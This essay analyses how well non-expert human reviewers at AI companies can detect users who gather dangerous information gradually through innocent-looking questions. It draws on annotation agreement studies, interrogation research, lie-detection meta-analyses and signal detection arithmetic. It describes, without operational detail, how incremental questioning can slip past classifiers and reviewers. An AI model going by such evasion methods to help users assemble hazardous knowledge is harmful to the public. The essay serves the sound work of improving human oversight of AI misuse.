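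κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

Two people who mark 2.9% and 4.8% of tweets at random will agree on about 92.6% of them. Correcting for chance agreement gives a kappa of about 0.23 for the students and about 0.53 for the specialists. The problem shows up after this correction here, but it wouldn't always. If both students had missed the same tweets and marked the same few, their kappa would have been a perfect 1.

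The specialists' labels may not have been right, and Patton and colleagues doubt that such posts have an objectively right label. They suggest that the specialists may have marked more tweets as aggressive to keep their community safe, since missing a threat could get someone they knew killed, while the students may have played aggression down for fear of stereotyping young Black people. The specialists also admitted in interviews that they sometimes picked the wrong label by accident. The 24% therefore measures how far the students matched the specialists, and part of the gap may come from different values rather than missing knowledge.

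Patton and colleagues also trained a simple statistical model to predict where the two groups would disagree. It used nine features that people had labelled in the images, such as handguns and hand gestures. After 50 tweets it scored about 0.55 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines how many of the disagreements the model finds with how many of its predictions are right. A baseline that used only the overall rate of disagreement scored about 0.25. A company could use a model like this to choose which cases a specialist should read, but specialists would first have to label some of the material.

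Experience as a moderator doesn't obviously make up for missing knowledge. In *Understanding Gen Alpha's Digital Language*, Mehta and Giunchiglia (2025) compared interpretations of 100 current slang expressions by 24 people aged 11 to 14, 18 parents and 12 professional moderators who had worked on platforms for young people. Some of these expressions can hide harassment. "Let him cook", for instance, may be encouragement or mockery depending on who writes it about whom.

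| Group | Basic meaning | Meaning in context | Safety risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 11 to 14 | 98% | 96% | 92% |
| Parents | 68% | 42% | 35% |
| Professional moderators | 72% | 45% | 38% |

The moderators understood most of the expressions at a basic level but recognised only 38% of the risks. That was 3 percentage points more than the parents, too small a difference to mean much with so few people. If professional practice were what reviewers mainly needed, the moderators should have done much better than the parents.

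The 92% is less impressive than it looks because the researchers worked out what the expressions meant with the help of 24 participants in the same age range, so young people partly set the answers they were scored against. The tasks also differed. Young people explained expressions in their own words, while the moderators worked through standardised cases that concentrated on borderline ones. The moderators' low score on risks is still notable, but the exact size of the gap between the groups is not reliable.

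A similar problem arises in political speech. *From Dogwhistles to Bullhorns* (2023) deals with expressions such as "inner city", which can carry a second, often inflammatory meaning for listeners who know it, while everyone else hears an ordinary phrase and takes it literally. The second meaning can't be worked out from the words alone, and the expressions keep changing so that outsiders don't catch on.

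The difference between coded language and gradual information-gathering matters for these numbers. Coded words have a hidden meaning, while a technical question usually means what it appears to mean, and a reviewer can look up any unfamiliar terms. But the reviewer won't learn from a definition what else someone would need to know to use the answer. Looking up terms should therefore help more with single questions than with a series.

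### People who label AI conversations

People who label conversations with AI systems usually work from written guidance, some of which is public. MLCommons, a non-profit industry association, runs a safety benchmark called AILuminate that tests chatbots in 12 hazard categories, including biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) sets out eight principles for annotators who judge whether a chatbot's answer is acceptable.

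The third principle is to assume benign intent. Ghosh and colleagues write that annotators usually label truly ambiguous material harmless, and that those who can't decide should flag the item for more review. This guidance sets a default for ambiguous items but doesn't measure how often annotators get them wrong.

The provision for further review is sensible, but it depends on the annotator feeling some doubt. The novices in the physics experiment weren't undecided about their categories, and a reader who knows no chemistry may likewise see nothing to flag in a question that a chemist might find borderline.

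Two other principles implicitly depend on expertise. Annotators should accept common knowledge, meaning information that is generic, high level and too indirect to act on. They should reject uncommon knowledge that would enable a crime or other dangerous activity, even when the user has shown no bad intent. But a person has to know a field fairly well to tell what is common knowledge in it. An undergraduate microbiology textbook looks obscure to most people, so they may mistake a truly obscure detail for ordinary textbook material.

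Ghosh and colleagues add that an answer can exceed common knowledge by turning available information into a plan of action. Gradual information-gathering closely resembles this, except that the user combines the information, so no single answer need contain the plan. The first version of AILuminate tested only exchanges of one prompt and one response. Ghosh and colleagues say that this leaves out hazards that emerge through extended dialogue, and they reserve longer conversations for later versions.

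For medical, legal, financial and electoral advice, annotators check only whether an answer gives advice and whether it carries a disclaimer, not whether the advice is true. Anybody can do that consistently without expertise. But for suicide and self-harm, a psychiatry group at Stanford was brought in to annotate unacceptable answers that "the average human annotator may miss".

To build the labels that train AILuminate's automatic evaluator, three people judged each exchange and the majority decided. Majority voting works well when each person is more often right than wrong. If each of three reviewers independently spots a dangerous item with probability p, the majority spots it with probability

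3p²(1 − p) + p³.

If three reviewers each have an independent probability p of recognizing a concerning item, a majority vote catches it with a probability of about 0.90 when p is 0.8, but only about 0.22 when p is 0.3. These values of p are only illustrations, and Ghosh and colleagues do not report such a figure for their annotators. But when most non-experts would miss an item, a majority vote is more likely to miss it than a single reviewer is. Escalating whenever any one of the three is worried would raise the 0.22 to about 0.66, but would also produce many more false alarms. Reviewers who lack the same knowledge will also tend to miss the same items, so a second and third opinion would add less than this calculation assumes.

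An older dataset shows such a gap between a crowd's vote and more experienced judges. For *DICES Dataset* (2023), members of the public rated the safety of a chatbot's replies in conversations, with the earlier turns shown. In-house trust and safety experts also labelled part of the dataset, with one expert giving each label and a pool of five then verifying it. The experts and the crowd's majority disagreed on 34% of these conversations. The experts alone judged 30% unsafe, and the crowd alone judged 4% unsafe.

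As in the Chicago study, the less expert group saw less danger. But the experts here write rating guidelines and oversee safety evaluations, so they specialize in safety policy rather than chemistry or medicine. A non-expert reviewer at an AI company, trained in the company's rules, may be more like these experts than like the crowd. The result is good evidence that such training matters, or at least that it changes how people judge, but it doesn't show what a trained reviewer without scientific knowledge would miss.

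Conversations with several turns also seem to be harder to judge than single exchanges. *SafeTutors* (2026), a benchmark for the safety of AI tutors in mathematics, physics and chemistry, reports agreement using Fleiss' kappa, a version of the kappa statistic for more than two raters. The crowd's kappa on chemistry was 0.70 for single exchanges and 0.66 for conversations. Kappa was also lower for conversations in every other subject and stage of rating. *SafeTutors* offers the explanation that raters of a longer conversation may disagree about when the risk appears, and about whether the early turns are part of it or just helpful preparation. This difficulty is acute for reviewers of a gradual series, because there may be no single turn at which the series becomes dangerous.

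Agreement in *SafeTutors* also fell as raters' training in the subject fell, from an average of 0.81 in the first stage of rating to 0.73 in the second and 0.68 among the crowd in the third. *SafeTutors* attributes the decline both to the difference in expertise and to the questions, which concerned the validity of the subject matter in the first stage but called for more subjective judgements about risk in later ones. In all three stages, agreement was between 0.04 and 0.05 lower for conversations than for single exchanges, so the drop was not noticeably smaller among raters with more training.

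This is the closest recent work comes to comparing specialists and lay people on safety labels in a scientific field. A limited search found no study from 2025 or 2026 that compared the two groups on dangerous biology, chemistry or computer security.

### When specialists disagree

The argument so far assumes that specialists would give better answers. A sceptic could reply that their answers would only be different, and there is good evidence for this from psychiatry. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI*, had three certified psychiatrists rate 360 AI-generated answers to invented messages about mental health, using the same rubric of eight aspects of safety and quality.

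The psychiatrists' agreement was poor. The researchers measured it with the intraclass correlation, which is near 1 when raters distinguish good answers from bad ones in the same way and near 0 when their scores have almost nothing in common. The correlation ranged from 0.087 to 0.295 across the eight aspects, below the 0.40 that researchers commonly treat as the minimum acceptable value. The psychiatrists disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, where a mistake could be fatal, and least about attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder.

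Some raters were consistently harsher than others, with average gaps of up to 1.69 points on a five-point scale. In interviews, each psychiatrist described a coherent approach: one put safety first, one put keeping the person engaged first, and one gave most weight to the person's culture. Jafari and colleagues conclude that averaging such scores produces a compromise none of the three would defend, and that adding more raters would not fix this.

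Three virologists reading the same flagged conversations might apply three different thresholds for concern. Specialists have disagreed in public about Anthropic's biology cases. Andrew Weber called the scientists weapons developers, while Gregory Koblentz thought it was a leap to infer a secret weapons programme.

But specialists can disagree about two things. In the croissant example, two bakers might disagree about how strongly the questions point to croissants, or only about how sure one should be before telling anybody. The second disagreement is about policy, and a company can settle it by setting a threshold. The psychiatrists seem to have disagreed mostly in the second way, over how much risk to tolerate and how directive an AI should be. Weber and Koblentz may have disagreed in both ways. A non-expert usually can't take part in the first kind of disagreement, because they don't know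 what the questions point to.

Psychiatry may also be an unusually hard case. Jafari and colleagues note that it has few biological tests to settle disagreements, and that clinicians normally rely on body language and a long history, neither of which a written answer provides. Specialists may agree more often on whether a laboratory technique is useful for a given purpose, since that is a more factual question, though a study of virologists could show otherwise. A virologist judging intent from a transcript still lacks outside evidence, as the psychiatrists did.

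Specialists might also be biased in a consistent direction. The Chicago specialists may have marked too much as aggressive because they feared for people they knew, and somebody who has spent a career preparing for epidemics could overreact for similar reasons. The opposite bias is also plausible, because people who handle dangerous material every day may stop noticing the danger.

One result from Patton and colleagues could be read that way. When an image showed a joint and the two groups disagreed about substance use, the students marked the tweet and the specialists didn't in about 95% of cases. The specialists may have grown used to cannabis, or they may have known that a joint in a picture often wasn't what the tweet was about, in which case the students were raising false alarms. The data can't separate the two explanations, and a company that hired specialists would have the same trouble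 interpreting a low number of flags from them.

A specialist's advantage is also limited to their own field. The baker who recognises croissants from three questions may learn nothing from three questions about cheese. So a company would need access to specialists in many subjects, and someone would have to decide which of them should see a given conversation. Under the process OpenAI describes, the first reader would most likely make that decision, and they can send a case to a chemist only after noticing that it involves chemistry.

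### The missing test

The obvious way to compare non-expert reviewers with specialists is to show both groups the same conversations, some of which contain gradual information-gathering, and count how many of those each group notices. A limited search found no published study that has done this.

Neither the 24% from Chicago nor the moderators' 38% on slang can serve as an estimate of how many gradual series a reviewer would catch. Both studies tested the reading of single posts or expressions, where the difficulty lay largely in local or coded meanings. A reviewer of AI conversations has advantages that those annotators lacked, such as the assistant's own answers, which often explain the subject in plain language. But the reviewer also has to notice connections between messages that may be days apart, which the Chicago annotators did not have to do.

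The evidence supports the direction of the error better than its size. When knowledge of a subject or a community changes what a message means, people without that knowledge tend to see less danger than people with it, and tend not to realise this. They can also see too much danger when an item looks alarming, as with the joints. A gradual series of questions looks ordinary, so a non-expert reviewer is more likely to miss it than to raise a false alarm.

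## How well do people notice a hidden purpose or a slow change?

The woman in the birthday example knew what a party requires, but she still told her friend about the date, the cake and the guest list. She missed his plan because he never said why he was asking and his questions came days apart. Knowing more about parties would not have helped her, and knowing more about chemistry might not help a reviewer who reads a similarly innocent-looking conversation about solvents. Psychologists have studied in the laboratory how people notice hidden purposes and slow changes, but most participants were in a different position from a reviewer, which sometimes made the task harder and sometimes easier.

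### What people think they have given away

The nearest laboratory equivalent of the woman's conversation comes from research on intelligence interviews. An interviewer questions a volunteer, who plays a source with knowledge of a fictional terrorist attack. The source wants something from the police but has ties to the group behind the attack, so the researchers ask the volunteer to reveal neither too much nor too little. Some interviewers use the "direct approach", a mixture of open and specific questions. Others use a technique modelled on that of Hanns Scharff, a German interrogator in the Second World War. According to an article from CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, Scharff drew information from captured Allied pilots without their realising what they had contributed.

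Researchers measure how much sources notice by comparing what the sources believe they revealed with what they did reveal. *Eliciting Information from Sources and Suspects* (May, 2017) describes one method. After the interview, the source marks on a checklist everything they think they revealed. Two coders who don't know the researchers' predictions then listen to the recording and mark what the source really said. Only information that was new to the interviewer counts.

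*Eliciting intelligence from sources* (Granhag, Montecinos and Oleszkiewicz, 2015) reports the first scientific test of the Scharff technique, although some follow-ups were published earlier. Interviewers used the technique with a third of the 93 sources, only open questions with another third, and only specific questions with the rest. All three groups revealed about the same amount of new information, which the technique is mainly meant to elicit. But the Scharff group found it harder to tell what the interviewer wanted to know. The Scharff and open-question groups also believed they had revealed significantly less than the specific-question group believed it had.

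Because the groups gave away similar amounts of information, the difference in how much they believed they had given away can't come from a difference in how much they said. Plain open questions misled people about as much as Scharff's technique did, so people can lose track of what they are giving away even without facing a skilled interrogator.

In the later comparisons, the technique usually produced more new information than the direct approach, and the two groups of sources made opposite mistakes about how much they had said.

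| Experiment | Sources | New information, compared with the direct approach | Scharff sources thought they had revealed | Direct-approach sources thought they had revealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May and colleagues | 90 | More | Less than they had | More than they had |
| Oleszkiewicz's thesis | 119 | More, with one of two versions | Less than they had | More than they had |
| Oleszkiewicz and colleagues | 66, three interviews each | More | Less, but not significantly | More than they had |

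May, Granhag and Oleszkiewicz (2014), in *Eliciting Intelligence Using the Scharff-Technique*, interviewed their 90 sources by phone. The experiment with 119 sources, summarised in Oleszkiewicz's doctoral thesis, *Eliciting human intelligence* (2016), took place face to face and allowed the sources to lie. Even so, sources interviewed with either version of the technique had more trouble working out the interviewer's aims than those asked direct questions, and they still underestimated how much they had revealed.

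The CREST article attributes the opposite mistakes to what sources assume the interviewer already knows. Sources who are asked explicit questions assume the interviewer knows very little, so they feel that nearly everything they say adds something. Sources who think the interviewer knows more feel that the same words add less.

A reviewer has to make a similar guess about what the user already knows. How long to chill the dough may be the last thing one person needs to learn before making croissants, while another may already know it, and the transcript may not show which is the case. The direct-approach results also suggest a possible cause of false alarms. If blunt questions make people feel that they have revealed more than they have, a reviewer might see a blunt question as more dangerous than a mild one that gets the same answer. This is only a guess, because the experiments did not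 test onlookers for this effect.

Gradual information-gathering often takes more than one conversation. In *Gathering human intelligence via repeated interviewing*, Oleszkiewicz, Granhag and Kleinman (2017) interviewed 66 students three times each, half with each approach, and told them that more interviews might follow the first. Across the three interviews, the Scharff group again underestimated its contribution, but the difference was too small to rule out chance. With only 33 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. People may also keep better count of what they reveal when they expect to be questioned again. The evidence that people underestimate what they give away is therefore good for a single conversation but weaker for a series.

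Warning reviewers may not solve the problem. Rantamäki, Antfolk and colleagues (2020), in *Eliciting intelligence from sources informed about counter‐interrogation strategies*, advised half of 120 sources before the interview to consider carefully what the interviewer already knew and to offer information that seemed to be known already. The advice made practically no difference, as advised sources revealed 1.62 pieces of already-known information on average and the others 1.65. Advised sources who faced the Scharff technique attempted more countermeasures but got no better results. Rantamäki and colleagues suggest that future studies try fuller training.

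The advice gave the sources a strategy for holding back, but nobody told them that the interviewer was hiding an aim, so the experiment can't show whether that warning would have worked. It does suggest that an instruction such as "look out for patterns" could make reviewers try harder without making them more successful.

When a user questions an AI assistant, the assistant takes the source's place and the reviewer is an onlooker. The reviewer's task should be easier than the source's, because a source has to talk, remember and guess at the interviewer's aims all at once, while a reviewer can read slowly and scroll back up. But the researchers had told the sources exactly which facts they held about the attack, and a non-expert reviewer often doesn't know which facts matter.

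Of the people in these experiments, the coders most resemble a reviewer, because they took no part in the conversation and worked from a recording. The researchers treated their marks as the truth. But in the experiment May describes, the case contained 24 pieces of information, 12 of which the interviewer already had, and the coders had to know which were which. A non-baker with a list of everything a croissant requires could tick off the user's questions just as reliably. A reviewer who opens a flagged conversation has no such list, because nobody has told them what the user is trying to make.

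### Deciding whether to believe a user

Some users state a purpose, such as writing a novel or preparing a lesson, and a reviewer has to decide whether to believe them. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined results from 206 published and unpublished documents in which 24,483 people judged whether others were lying. In a typical experiment, 41 people each judged 16 speakers, hearing one statement of just under a minute from each. On average, people were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Fewer than one in seven groups of judges did better than 60%, and the best group reached 73%.

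The judges recognised about 48% of the lies (their hit rate) and 61% of the truthful statements, so their false alarm rate was about 39%.

This is difficult partly because people look for the wrong things. Levine (2018) describes strong evidence that most people believe in non-verbal signs of lying. For instance, people in very different cultures expect liars to avoid eye contact. A reviewer who reads text can't be misled by that cue.

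People also tend to believe what they are told. According to Levine's truth-default theory, we normally assume others are honest and don't consider the alternative until something prompts us to, such as an obvious motive to lie, a contradiction or a warning from somebody else. This habit is sensible if most people are honest most of the time, but it means that we usually miss a lie when nothing prompts suspicion. Bond and DePaulo instead think that people picture liars as tormented by conscience, and so hesitate to judge an ordinary-seeming person to be a liar.

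Unlike the woman at lunch, a reviewer usually has a reason to be suspicious, because a flag is a warning that something may be wrong. Truth-default theory therefore predicts that reviewers will be less trusting than she was, at least while they take flags seriously. Written guidance can deliberately make them somewhat more trusting again, as when MLCommons tells AILuminate's annotators to assume benign intent.

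But a suspicious judge isn't necessarily a better one. In Bond and DePaulo's data, the groups that caught more lies also tended to disbelieve more truthful statements. The groups differed mainly in how suspicious they were, and much less in how well they could tell lies from truths. Psychologists separate the two with a measure called d′:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate),

where z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve. A d′ of 0 means that a judge can't tell lies from truths at all, however many of either they mark as lies. The average in these experiments was 0.24. Suppose that a judge with this d′ became suspicious enough to catch 70% of lies. The formula implies that they would also disbelieve about 61% of truthful statements. To catch 90% of lies, they would have to disbelieve about 85% of truthful ones.

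If reviewers were no better than this at judging a stated purpose, telling them to be more suspicious would help them catch more deceptive users, but almost entirely because they would flag more users overall, including honest ones.

Reviewers differ from people in conversation in several ways that matter surprisingly little for detecting lies, including not being able to hear a voice. In Bond and DePaulo's collection of studies, people who read a transcript were more accurate than people who watched silent video, and about as accurate as people who heard the sound, with or without the picture. Readers were also less likely to believe a speaker than people who watched video with sound were.

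Watching a conversation instead of taking part in it doesn't seem to affect lie detection much. Across eleven studies that compared the two, observers were about as accurate as people talking to the possible liar, but less trusting. A reviewer is therefore likely to be somewhat more sceptical than someone talking to the user, but not clearly better at telling who is lying.

In 20 comparisons, people whose jobs expose them to lies, such as police officers, judges, psychiatrists and auditors, were not measurably more accurate than other people judging the same statements. Their expertise was in dealing with liars rather than in the subject of the lies, so the result doesn't contradict the evidence that specialist knowledge of physics or local slang helps. A virologist may notice that a user's explanation makes no scientific sense when an experienced police interviewer would not.

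*Why Do Lie Catchers Fail* (2011) reports that people barely differ in their ability to detect lies, so a company would probably gain little by trying to hire unusually gifted judges.

Familiarity with the speaker helped a little. In experiments that tested it directly, accuracy was 56% for people who had seen the speaker before and 52% for those who hadn't. Across the wider set of studies, people were also more willing to believe speakers they had seen before. A reviewer who reads a long history of pleasant, unremarkable conversations might similarly judge the user slightly more accurately but also trust them slightly more. The reviewer may do worse if the user has prepared a story, since judges found planned lies somewhat harder to detect than unplanned ones.

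Reviewers work under different conditions from the judges in these experiments, so 54% is not an estimate of their accuracy. The judges had to decide on the spot, with no training or aids, and usually about a stranger's single short statement. A reviewer can check a claim against the rest of the conversation. If a user says they are preparing a lesson for ten-year-olds and then asks only about bulk prices, the mismatch gives the reviewer evidence unavailable to a judge watching a one-minute clip. Also, half the statements in most of the experiments were lies, whereas dangerous conversations are presumably much rarer, which creates other difficulties.

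A more basic mismatch is that lie detection requires a statement that could be false. The friend who asked about lemon cake never claimed that he wasn't planning a party. If a user only asks questions and gives no reason for them, the reviewer has no claim to doubt.

### Lists of warning signs

One response to poor judgement is to replace it with a list of things to look for. The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) tried this at airports. From fiscal year 2007, it trained behaviour detection officers to watch passengers for signs of stress, fear or deception and to send some for extra screening. By late 2013, the programme had cost about $900 million.

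The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, was not persuaded. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2013) drew on four reviews covering more than 400 studies and concluded that people detect deception from behaviour no better, or only slightly better, than chance. Of the 25 officers GAO interviewed, 21 said that some of the signs were subjective. The share of passengers sent for extra screening also varied significantly between airports, which raised doubts about whether officers were all applying the list the same way.

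The programme had some support from a 2011 validation study, in which officers using the signs were more likely than random selection to pick out high-risk passengers, such as someone carrying a fraudulent document. But the officers knew which passengers they were screening because of the signs and which at random, so they may have looked harder at the ones they already suspected. A company's test of its reviewers would have the same problem if the reviewers knew which conversations its classifiers had rated most worrying.

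TSA later cut its list from 94 signs to 36 and gave GAO 178 sources to support the shorter list. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2017) found valid evidence in only three of those sources, covering 8 of the 36 signs. Most of the rest were things like news articles, opinion pieces and screenshots of medical websites. TSA ended the separate programme that year and began moving its officers into ordinary screening.

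GAO showed that TSA lacked good evidence for the signs, not that the signs were useless, and the Department of Homeland Security disagreed with its analysis. The signs were also physical, such as how a passenger swallows or how wide their eyes are, so their record is poor evidence about signs a reviewer could find in text, such as a hidden location or a request that doesn't fit the user's stated job.

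The way the list failed is more relevant. People who knew airport security well chose signs that seemed plausible to them, and officers used those signs for years before anyone found out how little evidence supported them. A list of warning signs for gradual information-gathering could seem just as plausible to the people who wrote it. Comparing how often different reviewers escalate similar cases would at least show whether they read the list the same way. But as with the Chicago students, agreement wouldn't mean they were catching much.

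### Changes that arrive a little at a time

The woman at lunch noticed nothing partly because the purpose was hidden and partly because the change was slow. *When misconduct goes unnoticed* (Gino and Bazerman, 2009) was for years the standard evidence that people overlook wrongdoing when it develops slowly. In the first experiment, 76 people each saw a series of pictures of a jar of pennies, each with an estimate of how much money the jar held. Their main task was to approve or reject each estimate. To approve one, they had to sign a statement that they honestly believed it was within 10% of the true amount.

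The jar always held about $10. For half the participants, the estimates were accurate for ten rounds and jumped to about $14 in the eleventh. For the other half, the estimate crept up by 40 cents a round:

estimate in round n ≈ $10 + $0.40 × (n − 1), for rounds 1 to 11.

This passed the 10% limit in round 4, at about $11.20, and reached $14 in round 11. From then until round 16, both groups saw identical estimates of identical jars. If the second group approved more of them, the difference could only come from how the estimates had reached that level.

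Gino and Bazerman reported that people criticised others less when conduct worsened slowly. They suggested this happens because people compare each new action with the last one they accepted. An approver who does this sees a 40-cent difference each time and never the full $4. Gino and Bazerman attributed at least part of the effect to people failing to notice the change, rather than noticing it and keeping quiet.

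The experiment also gave approvers a financial reason to overlook estimates outside the limit. They earned 4% of any estimate they signed and nothing for one they rejected. They lost $5 if a spot check, which happened one time in ten, showed that they had signed an estimate outside the limit. Dishonestly signing a $14 estimate therefore earned them 56 cents against an average loss of 50 cents, which was slightly better than refusing. Gino and Bazerman had in mind accountants, who are in a similar position when they depend on a client's fees. Users don't pay reviewers, but a reviewer with a long queue may have other reasons to close a case quickly.

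This result is probably not reliable. In February 2025, Max Bazerman reported that he had taken part in a direct replication of a representative study from the paper, and that it did not confirm the original result. He was writing on Many Co-Authors, a website where Francesca Gino's co-authors describe the data behind their joint papers. He has "lost faith in the paper's claims" and no longer stands by them. He also reported that Gino had been involved in collecting the data for all four studies and that he had never had the raw data. FORRT's *FLoRA Replication Atlas*, a catalogue of attempts to repeat published findings, lists one failed replication of the paper, which may be the same one.

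A failed replication of one study means that the paper can't support the claim that a reviewer will overlook a conversation because it worsens by small steps. The failure doesn't prove, however, that people notice slow misconduct as readily as sudden misconduct.

The evidence from vision is stronger. Gino and Bazerman drew part of their reasoning from work by the psychologist Daniel Simons, which showed that people often miss gradual changes in plain view. In experiments of this kind, viewers look at a picture while something in it slowly fades away or changes colour. Many notice nothing, though the same change would be obvious if it happened suddenly. Because a slow change doesn't draw attention the way a sudden one does, viewers have to compare the picture with a memory of how it looked before, and most haven't memorised it.

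A reviewer can compare the start of a conversation with later messages without relying on memory, because the start is still on the page. They may also read a month of messages in ten minutes, so a change that was slow for the user is fairly quick for them. Reviewers lose these advantages if the company shows them only a few messages around each flag. If someone else cleared the same user's conversation last week, the new reviewer might treat that conversation as the standard for what is acceptable and check only whether this week's is worse.

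Rereading helps most when a conversation has changed for the worse between the first message and the last. If a user begins with the history of fireworks and ends by asking how to make one in a flat, a reader can see the drift by comparing the two messages. The woman would have learned nothing by comparing her friend's birthday questions, because the one about old flatmates was no more suspicious than the one about cake. Her friend's purpose became clear only when the questions were considered together.

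Gradual information-gathering can involve drift or only accumulation. The penny jar and fading picture experiments tested drift, and both ended with something plainly wrong or different on its own: a $14 estimate of a $10 jar, or a picture with an object missing. In a series of messages that only accumulates information, no message need be wrong on its own, even at the end. Neither kind of experiment tested that case, and a reviewer who has learned to look for escalation could read the whole series and correctly find none.

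### Obvious afterwards

After the party, the woman will probably say that she should have guessed when he asked about flatmates and brought up lemon cake. Psychologists call this hindsight bias, the tendency of people who know how something turned out to overestimate how predictable it was. Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated it in the 1970s with descriptions of unfamiliar historical events, including a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Readers who learned how an event had ended thought that ending more likely than other readers did, even when he asked them to answer as if they didn't know it.

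The psychologists Georgia Winters and Elizabeth Jeglic looked for hindsight bias in how people recognise sexual grooming, in which an abuser wins the trust of a child, and often of the adults around the child, before the abuse. Much of that behaviour looks like ordinary kindness. Winters and Jeglic gave students written accounts of an adult's dealings with a child. Students who learned that the adult later abused the child thought the abuse more foreseeable than students who didn't know the outcome. In related work, they found that people who read such accounts without the outcome had difficulty recognising potentially predatory behaviour.

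Of the participants so far, these readers were in the position closest to a reviewer's, because they were onlookers who read a written account and had to decide whether a series of individually ordinary acts amounted to something worse. Their task was probably easier in one respect, because an account written for an experiment is short and consists largely of the behaviour that matters. But they were students with no training in the subject, whereas a company's reviewers may know a good deal about grooming, which platforms have dealt with for years. Fewer reviewers will have learned to recognise a worrying series of questions about toxicology.

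Hindsight does more than make an outcome seem likelier. It also tells people where to look. Suppose that the woman and her friend exchanged 60 messages that month, about work, films and a broken boiler as well as the three that mattered. The number of ways to choose three messages out of 60 is

(60 × 59 × 58) / (3 × 2 × 1) = 34,220.

Before the party, she would have had to pick out the right one of those 34,220 combinations without knowing that there was anything to find, whereas afterwards she knows which one to reread. Nobody checks every combination, and a knowledgeable reader will discard most of them at once, but someone who doesn't know which details go together has no good way to narrow them down.

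The croissant example was easier than real life because it put three questions about dough next to each other. A baker would probably still have connected the questions if they had been scattered among others about train times and a cousin's wedding, but might have taken longer or missed one.

Anthropic's published cases were selected in the same way. Readers of its account of the buyer in Moscow see the price inquiries and the incriminating briefings within a few lines of each other, after investigators had already linked the two. Those readers can easily conclude that any attentive reviewer would have noticed.

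When a reviewer clears a conversation that later proves dangerous, the managers who reread it will know the outcome and are likely to conclude that the reviewer was careless. They may then retrain or replace someone who did as well as anybody could have. A fairer check would be to mix the conversation with harmless ones, give them all to reviewers who don't know the outcome, and count how many reviewers escalate it and how many of the harmless ones they escalate too.

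## How do rarity and workload affect what reviewers catch?

A company that tests its reviewers on a mix of dangerous and harmless conversations can measure each reviewer's hit rate and false alarm rate. Neither rate means much alone, because a reviewer could get a perfect hit rate by escalating every conversation or avoid all false alarms by clearing every one.

Signal detection theory, which engineers and psychologists worked out in the 1950s partly with radar operators in mind, puts the two numbers together. It is the source of d′, the measure that showed how poorly people tell lies from truths. The theory treats a reader's impression of a conversation as a number, x, which is higher the more worrying the conversation seems. For harmless conversations, x varies along a bell curve centred on 0. For concerning ones, it varies along an equally wide curve centred on d′. The curves overlap,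 since some harmless conversations look bad and some dangerous ones look fine. The reader escalates when x is above a threshold, c, which gives a hit rate H and a false alarm rate F of

H = Φ(d′ − c) and F = Φ(−c),

where Φ turns a position on the bell curve into a percentage. The function z does the reverse, so z(H) = d′ − c and z(F) = −c, and the threshold cancels out of d′ = z(H) − z(F). Sensitivity, d′, is therefore how different the two kinds of conversation look to a particular reader. The threshold is how worried that reader has to be before doing something.

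Telling reviewers to be stricter lowers their threshold but leaves their sensitivity (d′) unchanged, as it would for people judging lies. If a non-expert reviewer catches 60% of concerning conversations and wrongly escalates 5% of harmless ones, their d′ is about 1.9. A specialist who catches 85% with the same false alarm rate has a d′ of about 2.7. If the company orders the non-expert to catch 85% as well, the formula implies their false alarm rate will rise from 5% to about 19%.

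An instruction can raise reviewers' sensitivity if it gives them knowledge they lack. For example, a non-baker who is told that people asking about cold butter, folding and chilling are probably making layered pastry can use this to tell those conversations from others about baking. An instruction to "escalate more baking conversations" only lowers the threshold for escalation.

### Ten million conversations

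The numbers in this example are invented. Of 10 million conversations, 100 are concerning. A classifier flags 90% of those and 0.1% of the rest, and reviewers read everything it flags.

| Stage | Concerning | Harmless | Share concerning |
|---|---|---|---|
| All conversations | 100 | 9,999,900 | 0.001% |
| Flagged by the classifier | 90 | about 10,000 | 0.9% |
| Kept by non-experts (H = 60%, F = 5%) | 54 | about 500 | 10% |
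| Kept by specialists (H = 85%, F = 5%) | about 77 | about 500 | 13% |

This classifier is extremely good. Its d′ is about 4.4, far above the specialist's, and still more than 99% of its flags are wrong. With a base rate b, the share of flags that are concerning is

bH / (bH + (1 − b)F),

and when b is one in 100,000, even a tiny F produces far more false flags than there are real cases to find.

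At five minutes a case, reading all the flagged conversations takes about 840 hours. If the 10 million conversations arrived in a single day, the company would need about 105 people reading for eight hours. Real volumes are larger, as people sent ChatGPT about 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025. If the classifier's false alarm rate were 1% instead of 0.1%, the reading would take over 8,300 hours. A company therefore has a strong reason to set its classifier to flag only fairly obvious cases, which makes a series of mild questions harder to catch.

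An adult reads roughly 240 words a minute, so in five minutes a reviewer could get through about 1,200 words, or perhaps three or four of an assistant's longer answers. That may be enough to recognize a threat, but it would cover only a small part of a month of questions about pastry, and the reviewer would have to choose which part to read before knowing what mattered.

To save specialists' time, non-experts could read first and pass on the conversations that worry them. The specialists would then read about 554 conversations, which takes 46 hours instead of 840, and they could clear most of the 500 harmless ones. But they would not see the concerning conversations that the non-experts had cleared, so this arrangement can catch at most 54 of the original 100.

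The share of decisions a reviewer gets right is a misleading measure here. The non-expert in the example is right about 94.7% of the time, but someone who cleared all 10,090 flags without opening them would be right 99.1% of the time and catch nothing.

How strict a reviewer should be depends on how bad each mistake is. In signal detection theory, the best rule is to escalate when

A reviewer deciding whether to flag a conversation can compare how probable the evidence would be if the conversation were concerning with how probable it would be if the conversation were harmless. Flagging is justified when the ratio of the first probability to the second exceeds the number of harmless conversations per concerning one, multiplied by the harm of a false alarm relative to that of a miss. The rarer concerning conversations are, the stronger the evidence needed to flag one.

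The left side is the same sort of ratio that the baker used to recognise croissants. The queue of flags holds about 111 harmless conversations for each concerning one. If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the non-expert does best by escalating only when the evidence is at least 111 times as likely in a concerning conversation as in a harmless one. At that threshold, the non-expert catches about 6 of the 90 concerning conversations and raises 3 false alarms. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the non-expert using the best threshold catches 88 of the 90 but also escalates 58% of the harmless conversations. Non-experts then clear less than half the queue, and specialists have to read the rest.

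### People miss more when there is less to find

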